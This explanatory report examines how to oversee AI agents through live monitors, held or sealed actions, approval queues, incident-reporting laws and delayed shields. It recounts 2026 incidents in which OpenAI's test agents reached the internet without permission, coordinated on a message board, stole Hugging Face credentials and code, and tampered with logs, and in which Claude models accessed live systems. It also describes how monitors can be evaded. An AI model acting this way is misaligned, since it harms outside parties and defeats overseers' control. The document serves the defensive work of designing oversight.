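Even occasional mistaken requests can have this effect when danger is rare. With these payoffs, the operator should stop a grasp only if the chance of a broken bracket is above 430 / 1,270, or about 34%. Suppose that 1% of brackets are broken and the robot always asks about those. If it also asks by mistake about 2% of the sound ones, only 33.6% of its requests involve a broken bracket. An operator who can't inspect the shelf would then do better to approve every request, including those for broken brackets.

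Tong's result is purely theoretical and assumes that the robot shares the operator's goals and knows about the danger. The pump agent bid $56,000 because of an error it hadn't noticed, so it had no reason to ask. An agent with goals of its own might choose not to ask. A separate monitor can catch such cases because it doesn't depend on the agent to report a problem.

### What AI developers do now

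OpenAI built a monitor like this in 2026 for a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had paused the model's internal use after unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would have approved. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. A pause stops later actions but may not stop the one that triggered it.

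To test the monitor and its other new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. But one of the misses was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and said several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It did not publish figures for how much of the model's use the monitor covers or how fast users respond to its alerts.

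After its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic announced changes on 31 August 2026 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The changes included real-time monitoring, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic said that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance. In one of its risk assessments, Anthropic lists internal monitoring among its safeguards and says it hopes to improve the coverage. Anthropic also checks records after the fact, but GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders can't judge from published information how well this works.

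A monitor that reviews each action before it runs can block harmful ones. The Indian Express describes a basic version from METR, an AI safety research organisation, in which an AI model examines every proposed action. If one looks harmful, the monitor pauses the evaluation and calls a person. METR found that this can fail if the action falls outside the monitor's criteria, never reaches the monitor or evades detection, or if the person wrongly approves it.

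Chetan Arora of Monash University told the newspaper that current systems are also likely to miss slow, persistent attempts, coordination between agents, and the misuse of permitted tools. Agents may also try to tamper with their own logs, as roughly one in five of those involved in the July attack on Hugging Face did. Live monitoring doesn't help if the agent can change the record the monitor reads, so that record needs some of the same protection as a sealed log.

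Most companies that use agents are less equipped to monitor them than the developers are. Srikumar and Nguyen say that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the scale companies now deploy them. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI found that the frameworks for building agents don't consistently produce the records companies need to monitor those agents.

### Too much to read

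Agents work at a speed and scale that "defy traditional monitoring mechanisms" (*Governing AI Agents*, 2025). A second AI model can check every step, but *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that this costs more than running the agent. People must then investigate whatever the model flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres, who similarly investigate alerts about computer intrusions, experience burnout.

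One way to reduce the computation that monitoring needs is to run a simple check on everything and a more intensive one on the few cases that look suspicious. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's filters for policy violations in its models' output, where this approach cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%. An agent's actions may be harder to screen than text, because the problem may lie in how the steps fit together.

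*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tests monitors directly on agents. The monitors take microseconds per step and were trained only on runs that went well. Across 2,823 runs, the best one detected 71% of failures with a false-alarm budget of 5%. Suppose this means that 5% of healthy runs set off an alarm, and that ten runs in every thousand fail. The monitor would then catch about seven of the ten failures and raise about 50 false alarms. A person would have to review about 57 runs instead of 1,000, but about seven in eight alarms would be false and three failures would be missed.

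Srikumar and Nguyen also note that network engineers coped with heavy traffic by recording a sample, such as one data packet in a thousand. A sample can show that an agent often overpays, but it would almost certainly miss a single $56,000 bid. They therefore also recommend watching the riskiest uses more closely, so that an agent checking loan applications gets more attention than one summarising meetings.

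Delaying the review doesn't reduce the amount to read. OpenAI is now going through 50 petabytes of data to find out what its agents did in recent incidents. This reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day, even with AI doing some of the reading.

### What a person can usefully watch

Passi and Singh studied a biology laboratory where researchers test how well AI agents do ordinary lab work. The researchers run the agents on set tasks and examine the outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching live. This is how they discovered that an agent had used one fly to represent a whole group.

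Another task shows how live monitoring could work. An agent had to decide, for each frame of a video, whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher checked the analysis by graphing the positions of the two front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A biologist can see this in seconds without reading the agent's log.

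Some mistakes also don't show up in the graph. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts at one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks right.

Passi and Singh recommend that designers show people a few signs of trouble while there is still time to act, instead of a scrolling log of everything the agent does. Choosing those signs requires knowing the work. A purchasing manager might track the price per pump against the market price, which would make the jump from $240 to $280 obvious.

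The fieldwork covers people testing agents, though, not people relying on them. If an agent makes a mistake on a test task, the researchers can run the task again, so they lose little by finding out later. Watching the agent's results live would also not have exposed the one-fly shortcut, which was visible only in the agent's steps.

### Approval fatigue and the cost of waiting

Many companies keep a person in charge by having the agent ask permission before important actions. When OpenAI launched an agent in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because the agent would ask first. But people who receive many harmless requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Reliable agents can make this worse. Passi and Singh argue that such agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent.

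The person who clicks "approve" may also take the blame for a failure they had no real chance of spotting. Passi and Singh call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term, which refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

If people stop reading approval requests because most are harmless, the obvious remedy is to ask less often. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five levels by how easily someone can reverse them, and use software to ask for approval according to the level. They tested this on 2,158 recorded runs. In all 29 runs where they could trace an attack to a particular action, the software stopped that action for approval. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or changes data, stopped it in 18. The software added nine requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

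A person could plausibly read that many requests with care, but the labels are less certain. A reviewer working with AI help approved 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched those in Waghmare and Sufi's registry. In experiments with files and databases, Waghmare and Sufi also found that whether someone can undo a change depends on whether the software saved the earlier version and on what has changed since. A label assigned in advance may therefore be wrong by the time the agent acts.

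Each request also makes the agent wait. In Tong's example, the robot thinks there is an even chance that asking will prevent a loss of 840, so if the delay caused a loss of more than 420, the robot and the operator would do better with no requests at all. The loss could easily be that large in a live negotiation, where a rival may buy the pumps during the wait.

However, real-time monitoring can delay only the actions that software flags and let ordinary bids through immediately. The length of each wait depends on how quickly a person responds, and the number of waits depends on how often the monitor is wrong. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt users less often without weakening the protection.

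### Alerts that nobody acts on

An early warning is useful only if it reaches someone who understands it and can stop the agent. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) describes how an early warning failed at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. Weeks earlier, security staff had noticed that agents in an evaluation were using a shared software service as a message board, but advised that the evaluation could continue. When the agents' activity later disrupted the service, the people leading the response didn't know about the message board. They fixed the fault they had found, and the evaluations resumed.

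OpenAI has also tested its current monitor of models' written reasoning on the records of those evaluations. It reports that the monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

A supporter of delay could fairly say that live access gained OpenAI very little here, but Singh draws a different lesson. He wants OpenAI's safety team to review findings from both researchers and security staff, with the power to refuse a restart and a duty to record its reasons for allowing one. In their joint report, Passi and Singh recommend more broadly that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent or revoke its access, and give those people the time and training to do it.

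A spending cap works at any hour without a person. A bid that calls for judgment needs someone to review it, so the benefit of live monitoring depends on how soon that person looks. If the monitor only sends an alert at two in the morning and the auditor reads it at nine, the supplier may already have accepted the bid. If the monitor also pauses the agent, the auditor can still stop the bid at nine, but the rival has had seven hours to buy the pumps.

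## The case for holding actions back and giving overseers different delays

The manufacturer has options between an auditor who reads every bid live and one who reads nothing until the deal closes. It can hold each final bid back from the supplier until someone has checked it. It can also let one overseer read the bids immediately and make the others wait. People who favour these arrangements think the dispute over whether to seal bids or watch them live mostly comes from assuming that all overseers must have the same delay.

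Holding an action back matters most when a stop button would come too late. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. They object that the Act treats halting a system as straightforward, although an agent may already have placed an irreversible order and there may be no safe state to return to.

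### Sealing a proposal and checking it again

Some holds last only milliseconds. *When AI Agents Commit* describes a supply-chain agent that reads stock levels, looks up a vendor's certificate, applies a spending policy and confirms that a manager has approved the purchase. While the agent prepares its order, another order may use up the stock, the issuer may withdraw the certificate, the company may lower its spending limit, or the manager may withdraw approval. An ordinary database would at most detect the change in stock.

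The paper's protocol checks all four before the order takes effect:

1. Trusted software supplies all the agent's information and records each item the agent receives.
2. The agent proposes an order. The software works out exactly what the order would change and which checks it must pass, then seals all of this with a hash. Nobody can drop a check afterwards.
3. The software locks the database records that the order depends on, so that they can't change during the check. For facts held elsewhere, such as the certificate, it can get a signed promise from the issuer that the fact will stay the same until the order is complete.
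4. It compares the current data, evidence, policy and approvals with the sealed proposal.
5. If the order passes, the software executes it and writes a receipt in the same step. If the order fails, nothing happens, and the agent has to propose it again.

A strict version refuses the order if anything the agent relied on has changed, while a more lenient version accepts any order that still satisfies the current rules. When the researchers changed outside information during a fifth of the transactions, the strict version completed 80.1% of all transactions and the lenient one 92.8%. The checks added an average delay of 3.22 milliseconds, which no rival could exploit.

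The researchers also ran 28 test scenarios 100 times each. An ordinary database accepted every order whose approval had expired or been revoked, while the paper reports that the protocol made no unjustified changes. But one of its results looks wrong. The agent orders 60 units while the company's existing exposure rises from 20 to 45 and its cap falls from 100 to 80. The order would bring the total to 105, so it should fail, as the paper states when it introduces the example. Yet in the reported results, the lenient version accepts the order every time, on the grounds that 60 + 45 ≤ 80. Either the write-up contains a mistake, or the prototype accepted an order it was meant to stop.

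Like the proofs of compliance described earlier, the protocol enforces only the rules it is given, so it would accept a $49,000 bid for pumps the factory doesn't need.

### Waiting for a person

A person may have to check whether the factory needs the pumps, which can be slow. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system in which an agent's owner lists the kinds of action that require approval. When the agent attempts one, the software logs the request and holds the action, and the agent can continue with other work. If the owner sets a time limit and nobody answers in time, the software treats the request as rejected. A bid held at two in the morning would therefore lapse, which is safer than treating silence as approval but might mean losing the pumps.

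When a request is rejected or expires, the agent also loses a fifth of the computing budget reserved for the action. The deduction covers work the system has already done, and it might also discourage an agent from flooding its reviewer with requests. The paper leaves the best size for the deduction to future work.

*Magentic-UI* (2025), a prototype in which people and agents work together, holds actions for the user's approval based on how hard they are to undo. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button can have different effects, so an AI model judges whether each click needs approval.

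Reviewing actions in batches can save time. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen imagines a recruiting agent whose session leaves 17 actions waiting for review: eight emails, three interview bookings, five updates to candidates' records and a message to the hiring manager. The agent also tries to delete a candidate's file, which the software holds separately for explicit approval. Miclchen guesses that a person could skim the batch in three to five minutes. But a button that approves all 17 at once makes it easy to approve them without reading, as people with approval fatigue already do.

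Holding an action can mislead the agent too. If it treats a queued email as sent, it may send a follow-up about a message nobody received. The software can tell the agent that the email is pending, or let it continue as if the email had been sent and correct any discrepancies later. With the second method, one rejected email could invalidate much of the agent's later work.

The longer an action is held, the more the relevant facts can change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends checking the steps that depend on a held action against current information before they run. The held bid needs the same check, since the market price may have moved in half an hour. The person should review the bid before the software locks any records, because a half-hour lock would block every other purchase that needed those records.

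Holding an action back is less disruptive when nobody is waiting for the result. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers an agent that writes code for an AI company and might be scheming against it. If nothing the agent writes can run anywhere important until it passes review, a slow response to an alarm does less harm. Some alarms will still come after the company has accepted the code. Staff would then have to trace everything the agent had contributed since the last version known to be clean, remove it from every build and check it again.

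### Cancelling a deal after it takes effect

A cancellation period lets the deal go ahead while leaving time to cancel it. The cost of cancelling falls partly on the supplier, who may already have shipped goods or hired subcontractors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends that agreements also name an arbitrator and specify what will count as evidence. A sealed record of the bids would help, because neither side could alter them after the dispute began.

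The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* discusses the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most US states have adopted. The Act already lets individuals void a transaction made by an agent if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. This gives sellers a good reason to include a confirmation step, but a company buying pumps probably couldn't rely on the rule, because it was written for individuals.

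*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes keeping the buyer's money in escrow, where neither side can spend it, until the seller delivers. It sets three deadlines: when the seller must issue the goods, when the buyer can reclaim the money, and when the seller's reservation of the stock expires. The protocol leaves a margin between the deadlines so that a slow payment can't upset their order. Without that margin, a seller might issue a ticket just after the buyer could reclaim the money, and the buyer could end up with both the ticket and the refund. The protocol also specifies who can confirm delivery, what the confirmation proves and how long anyone has to challenge it.

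If the manufacturer's $56,000 stayed in escrow until day ten, an auditor who read the bids on day nine could still object before the supplier was paid.

A waiting period can be useful even if nobody reviews the agents' actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical market where thousands of shopping agents respond to one seller's price cut by switching to that seller at once. The seller raises its price to cope with demand, and the agents all switch again. A compulsory delay between each agent's decision and its purchase would slow the cycle and give sellers and regulators time to respond. The report compares this risk to the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading helped briefly wipe about $1 trillion off US shares.

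### When the wait delays a repair

Some blockchain services publish every approved change to their code before it takes effect. Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, lets holders of its COMP token vote on changes. In 2021, each proposal needed two days of public review and three days of voting. If it passed, users who disliked the result had two days to withdraw their money before the change took effect.

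At the end of September 2021, an update that had gone through this process turned out to have a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than Compound owed them. About 280,000 tokens, then worth around $80 million, were at risk. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any fix would have to go through the same seven-day process. A few days later, someone moved about 200,000 more tokens into the faulty program, using a function that anyone could call.

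The process gave everyone a week to inspect the faulty code, but no one caught the bug. It then delayed the repair, which needed review and a vote as well as the final two-day wait.

Compound had a group that could immediately pause some functions, including borrowing, but it couldn't pause the token payments. A system with a waiting period needs an emergency pause that covers everything the system can pay out. It is reasonable to make stopping easier than starting, because a mistaken pause usually does less damage than a mistaken payment. But the manufacturer would lose the pumps if someone paused its agent in the last minute of an auction.

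### A different delay for each overseer

Different overseers need different information about an agent's actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests that developers need every step and error, operators need current warnings, and auditors need to know which permissions and policies applied. Someone affected by an agent may need to know only what it did to them, who is responsible and how to get it corrected. Shi and DiFranzo would give each group its own view of the same record, with a shared identifier for each action linking the views.

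Their proposal concerns what each group sees, but the company could also vary when each group sees it. A program could read the pump bids first, then the purchasing manager, then the auditor. A regulator might see them only if there is a complaint. If all of them receive the same commitment when the agent bids, the auditor can later check that the manager saw the same bid.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a US bill that would require agents representing people online to keep real-time records of their actions and make those records available to the user. The user could still receive a real-time record late, so the length of any delay would matter as much as the record itself.

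Giving each overseer a different delay also partly addresses the worry that overseers will influence the agent's bids. The auditor can't steer bids they can't yet read, and the program can refuse a bid only on fixed grounds. But the manager still sees bids early enough to press for conventional ones.

### The precedent in algorithmic trading

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) already requires investment firms to monitor their automated trading programs in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, a capability called "kill functionality". They must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours.

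A companion regulation for exchanges, published on EUR-Lex, explains that the five-second limit exists because an alert is effective only if it comes as close to instantly as technology allows.

Authorities receive the details later. EU firms have until the end of the next working day to report their transactions. The 2012 US rule for the consolidated audit trail, a central record of orders and trades, set a deadline of 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day. Regulators can wait overnight because the firm is responsible for stopping a faulty program, while regulators look for misconduct, including patterns across many firms.

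The comparison with AI agents holds best for spending and other things a program can measure. A trade has a price, a quantity and a few other standard details, so a firm can easily set limits on it. A purchasing agent's email to a supplier could reveal a secret or make an unwise promise without triggering an alert. The kill function also works only on orders that haven't gone through.

### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

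Laws on advanced AI also give governments information after the developer has it, although they cover much more serious events than an overpriced order of pumps. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the events covered in California include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model.

| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Status |
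|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The company becomes aware of the incident, but it must report sooner if it establishes a likely link to its system | Adopted in 2024 for high-risk systems, with duties that start in stages |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident or, for the shorter deadline, the imminent risk | In force since January 2026 |
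| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

California's law starts the 15-day period at discovery (statute text, published by Counsel Stack) and sets a 24-hour deadline for imminent threats (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law?*). The final version of New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

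Accounts written before New York's final amendment differ on when those hours begin. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a description that counts from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* refers instead to a reasonable belief. The difference could matter because a company that suspects an incident might investigate for weeks before formally concluding that one happened.

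In all three places, the deadline depends on what the company knows. Suppose an agent causes a reportable incident in California on day zero, but its record stays sealed from everyone until day nine. If nobody learns of the incident another way, the company discovers it on day nine and has until day 24 to report it. Sealing the record from its own staff would give the company nine more days to report the incident. With an inside monitor, the reporting period would start sooner, though a company might argue that it hadn't discovered anything until a person read the alert.

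The public learns about incidents later than the government does. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to CalMatters, although officials can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. New York exempts them too. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the state will publish anonymized, combined information about incidents once a year from January 2028. New Yorkers could wait more than a year to read about an incident, and may never learn which company was involved.

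### Opening a record in an emergency

If a supplier reports that the pump agent has threatened its staff, the auditor shouldn't have to wait until day nine.

The auditor may not need to read any bids before pausing the pump agent, just as a trading firm can cancel its orders without examining each one. Pausing the agent doesn't reveal its bids, so one person can have that power with less risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends controls that the agent can't tamper with and that allow a range of responses, from slowing it down to shutting it off completely. It makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary.

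Opening the record early can leak it, so that should require more people. The manufacturer could divide the key among two of its own staff, two people at the audit firm and one at an outside law firm, and require any three to agree. Neither the manufacturer nor the audit firm could then open the record alone, and neither could block the others. A request might go through these steps:

1. The person who wants to open the record names the deal and gives a reason.
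2. The software writes the request to an append-only log.
3. Three key-holders agree, and the software adds their names to the log before releasing the key.
4. They open the record of that deal only, which requires a separate key for each deal.
5. After the deal closes, someone who took no part in the decision reviews it, and anyone whose confidential information was in the record can see the log entry.

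A court or regulator could order the key-holders to act, but an order wouldn't speed up a time-lock puzzle.

Hospitals have a similar arrangement called "breaking the glass". In an emergency, a doctor can override the restrictions on a patient's record, and the system logs the access for later review. This protects patients only if overrides are rare enough for someone to check them properly. If the pump auditors opened one record in three early, the delay would protect little, and reviewers would probably start approving log entries without reading them.

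People can also invent an emergency. The rival could send an anonymous tip about fraud, then bribe one of the people who opened the bids. Reviewers might later identify the culprit, but they couldn't make the bids secret again. Conversely, staff who want to hide an overspend can insist that nothing urgent has happened. Any key-holder, including those outside the company, should therefore be able to request an opening.

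### Who controls the inside monitor

Critics point out that the overseer with the earliest access usually works for the company being overseen. If the manufacturer's own software misses the $56,000 bid, or a manager switches the software off to close the deal, the auditor still learns about it only on day nine, as they would if the record had been sealed from everyone. Giving each overseer a different delay is then hardly better than giving them all the same long one.

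Public documents seldom show that the monitor is independent. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers and other public sources about agent systems. Forty clearly showed how the agent's tools worked, but only four clearly showed that the monitor was independent of the agent, and only one showed how an affected person could challenge an action. The sample isn't representative, and companies may have controls they don't describe, but outsiders can't rely on controls they have no evidence for.

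The trading rules deal with part of this problem. Both the trader and a separate risk team must watch the programs. According to the version of the regulation published by Better Regulation, the people checking the trader must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. But they can still work for the same firm, so the rule helps against a reckless trader but much less against a firm whose leaders want the profit.

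A stronger safeguard is to place outside evaluators inside the company. An employee of the audit firm could sit in the manufacturer's office and read each bid as the agent made it, with the power to hold one. US bank regulators already station examiners permanently at the largest banks, with mixed results. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012, when a London trading operation lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had not given the regulator important information about the trades.

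An embedded evaluator therefore needs to see the agent's actions directly, rather than through the company's summary. They also need a contract that the manufacturer can't cancel when it dislikes a decision, and the power to hold a bid, because otherwise they could see the agent overspend but couldn't stop it.

Embedding an evaluator brings back some of the risk of leaks. The manufacturer could require evaluators to read the bids on its own computers and to tell nobody at the audit firm about them until the deal closed, except in an emergency. It would then have to trust only one or two named people with its bids, rather than the whole firm.

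## How much harm a delay lets through

Whether the manufacturer can accept a delay depends largely on whether its agent is likely to keep repeating a mistake. A repeated mistake costs more every hour, while a single overpayment that nobody can cancel costs the same whether the auditor finds it in a minute or a year.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose an agent's mistake does some harm H₀ immediately and then causes further harm at a constant rate h until someone stops it. As before, e is the time at which the action takes effect, and d, r and i are the times of disclosure, review and intervention. The total loss is

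L = H₀ + h(i − e)

and the wait has three parts:

i − e = (d − e) + (r − d) + (i − r)

These are the disclosure delay, the time until an overseer has reviewed the record, and the time it takes to intervene.

Suppose an ordering agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, and 2% of them cost the company $50 each. That makes 20 harmful actions an hour, so h is $1,000 an hour. If H₀ is zero, a five-minute delay costs about $83 and a one-day delay costs $24,000.

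Shortening the disclosure delay helps a lot only if the delay makes up most of the time before the agent is suspended. Suppose the company loses $1,000 an hour until then. If the record stays sealed for a day, and the auditor then needs two hours to find the problem and one to suspend the agent, the company loses $27,000. Opening the record twelve hours sooner would save $12,000. But if the record opens after five minutes and the auditor still needs three hours, the company loses $3,083, and removing the delay altogether would save only $83.

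The company can also use the model to decide whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose that showing the auditor everything immediately carries a 20% chance of a leak that would cost $10,000. Sealing the records for a day avoids an expected loss of $2,000. If the agent were certain to develop the fault described above, the seal would cost $24,000, far more than it saves. If the chance of a fault is 1%, the expected cost is only $240, and the seal is worthwhile. The cost and the saving are equal when the chance of a fault is about 8%. People who disagree about delay may therefore be disagreeing about how often agents go wrong, which is hard to know for a new agent.

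The rate of harm is rarely constant, though. If it doubles every six hours because other agents copy the mistake, a one-day delay costs about $130,000 instead of $24,000. If the agent finishes its task after an hour, the loss stops at $1,000, even if the delay lasts a week.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The loss from a single action depends on whether someone intervenes while it can still be undone. Let w be the length of time after the action takes effect during which it can be undone, and let H be the harm if nobody undoes it. Ignoring the cost of undoing it, the loss is zero if i − e is at most w, and H otherwise.

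The loss from the pump contract jumps from zero to $6,000 once the seven days to cancel have passed. Cutting the wait from nine days to eight therefore saves nothing, while cutting it from eight to six saves the whole $6,000. If the agent instead leaks a confidential bid to the rival, w is zero, and the loss is the same whatever the delay.

| Harm | Someone steps in after five minutes | After one day | After nine days |
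|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated errors costing $1,000 an hour | $83 | $24,000 | $216,000 |
| A $6,000 overspend that the company can cancel for seven days | $0 | $0 | $6,000 |
| A leaked bid that costs the company $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

Only a check before the action, such as a held action, could prevent the leak.

Prompt disclosure can't undo permanent damage, but it can prevent a repeat. Suppose one in every 100,000 of an agent's actions does $1 million of permanent damage. At 1,000 actions an hour, this happens about once every 100 hours. The chance that the agent does it again before the company finds out is roughly one in five if that takes a day, and less than one in a thousand if it takes five minutes.

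Many actions fall in between. Changing a stolen password stops the thief from using it again, but doesn't undo what the thief has already done with it. In such cases, some of the harm is permanent from the start, and the rest grows until someone acts.

### Monitors that see the world late

An overseer may also have to approve new actions using outdated information. A shield is a program that blocks or replaces an agent's dangerous actions. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) extends shields to situations where observations arrive late. He also tests whether shields prevent collisions in simulated vehicles.

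Suppose the shield receives each state δ steps late. At step t it has the state from step t − δ and a record of the actions it has allowed since. From these it can compute the set of states the system might be in now. To guarantee safety, it can allow only actions that are safe in all of those states.

For example, a program approves payments for pumps from an account that other departments also use. It must never approve a payment that the account can't cover. The other departments spend at most $2,000 a minute between them. The program's latest information is that the account held $20,000 δ minutes ago, and it has approved nothing since. The account must now hold at least

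$20,000 − $2,000 × δ

so this is the largest payment the program can safely approve. With no delay the limit is $20,000. With a delay of five minutes it is $10,000, and with ten minutes the program has to refuse everything.

On a quiet day, when the other departments may have spent nothing, the program with the five-minute delay would refuse a $15,000 payment that the account could cover. The company could tell it to assume typical spending of $500 a minute instead. It would then approve payments of up to $17,500, but on a busy day some of those payments would overdraw the account. A delay therefore makes the monitor either block more harmless actions or protect the company less.

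A longer delay never makes a shield safer, and it can prevent the shield from keeping the system safe. A shield with fresh information could always act on only the older information, so it can keep the system safe wherever a delayed shield can.

In the full theory, an action must be safe now and also leave the shield with safe choices later, when its information will still be δ steps old. A car travelling at 15 metres a second covers 7.5 metres in half a second, so a shield that receives road data half a second late must start braking that much sooner. The payment program can refuse every payment until its information improves, but a moving car has no equivalent option, so a long enough delay may leave it with no safe choice.

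These guarantees depend on a model that includes everything that could happen in the environment. Cano Córdoba also works with probabilistic shields, which can allow an action when the danger is unlikely enough.

An auditor who can't read the pump bids until day nine has less to work with than any of these shields, which at least see the action they have to judge. The theory applies more directly to a partly sealed system, such as a program that sees each new pump bid immediately but receives the spending of the company's other agents a day late. To be sure of staying within the budget, the program would have to set aside the most those agents could have spent that day.

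### The attack on Hugging Face

In several incidents in 2026, people found out or were told what agents had done only after a long delay. Nobody planned these delays or sealed records to create them, so the incidents can show the harm caused by noticing or reporting something late, but they don't test the effect of sealing records.

The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which were taking a cybersecurity test. The times below come from OpenAI's technical report, except the time of the agents' last action, which comes from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own account by the IT firm noze.

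| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misusing a shared service, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After the service fails, staff find that agents have taken control of it, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's systems |
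| 11 July, 05:04 | Agents share Hugging Face credentials with one another |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run a command on Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last action, after Hugging Face cuts off network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
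| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

The agents had internet access for about 76 hours before they obtained any confidential data from Hugging Face. If OpenAI had stopped the tests in that time, it would have prevented the attack.

Once the attack began, some of the harm happened too fast for a person to prevent. The agents shared the credentials 26 minutes after they first obtained confidential data, but took another eleven hours to run a command on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitor detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An hour's delay from 04:38 would have been too long to keep the credentials from spreading,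 but short enough to stop the agents before they ran the command.

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private collections of its source code. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test's challenges and their solutions. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Those steps limited further damage but couldn't make the source code private again.

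The attack also grew quickly, whereas the harm in the model is constant. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one agent set up the main message board on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. These figures are estimates, because METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the records.

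Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the attackers took between 9 and 13 July, 44% of them on 11 July. By noze's daily counts, stopping the agents at the end of 10 July would have prevented 72% of the actions, including the whole breach of Hugging Face's production systems, while stopping them a day later would have prevented only 29%. The number of actions is a crude measure of harm, but these counts suggest that a one-day delay can matter a lot, depending on when it happens.

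### Seeing a problem and acting on it

Earlier access to the records wouldn't necessarily have led OpenAI to act sooner. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Staff left the service running after the June alert and shut it down only when it failed in July. Strange behaviour is easier to dismiss than an outage when the agents are supposed to be hacking something.

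Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible came from tests that began after the repairs, and they used a different weakness. But a closer look at the message board might have made OpenAI more careful about restarting. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced warnings during the attack, according to noze, but the company failed to prioritize or connect them in time. The attack also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

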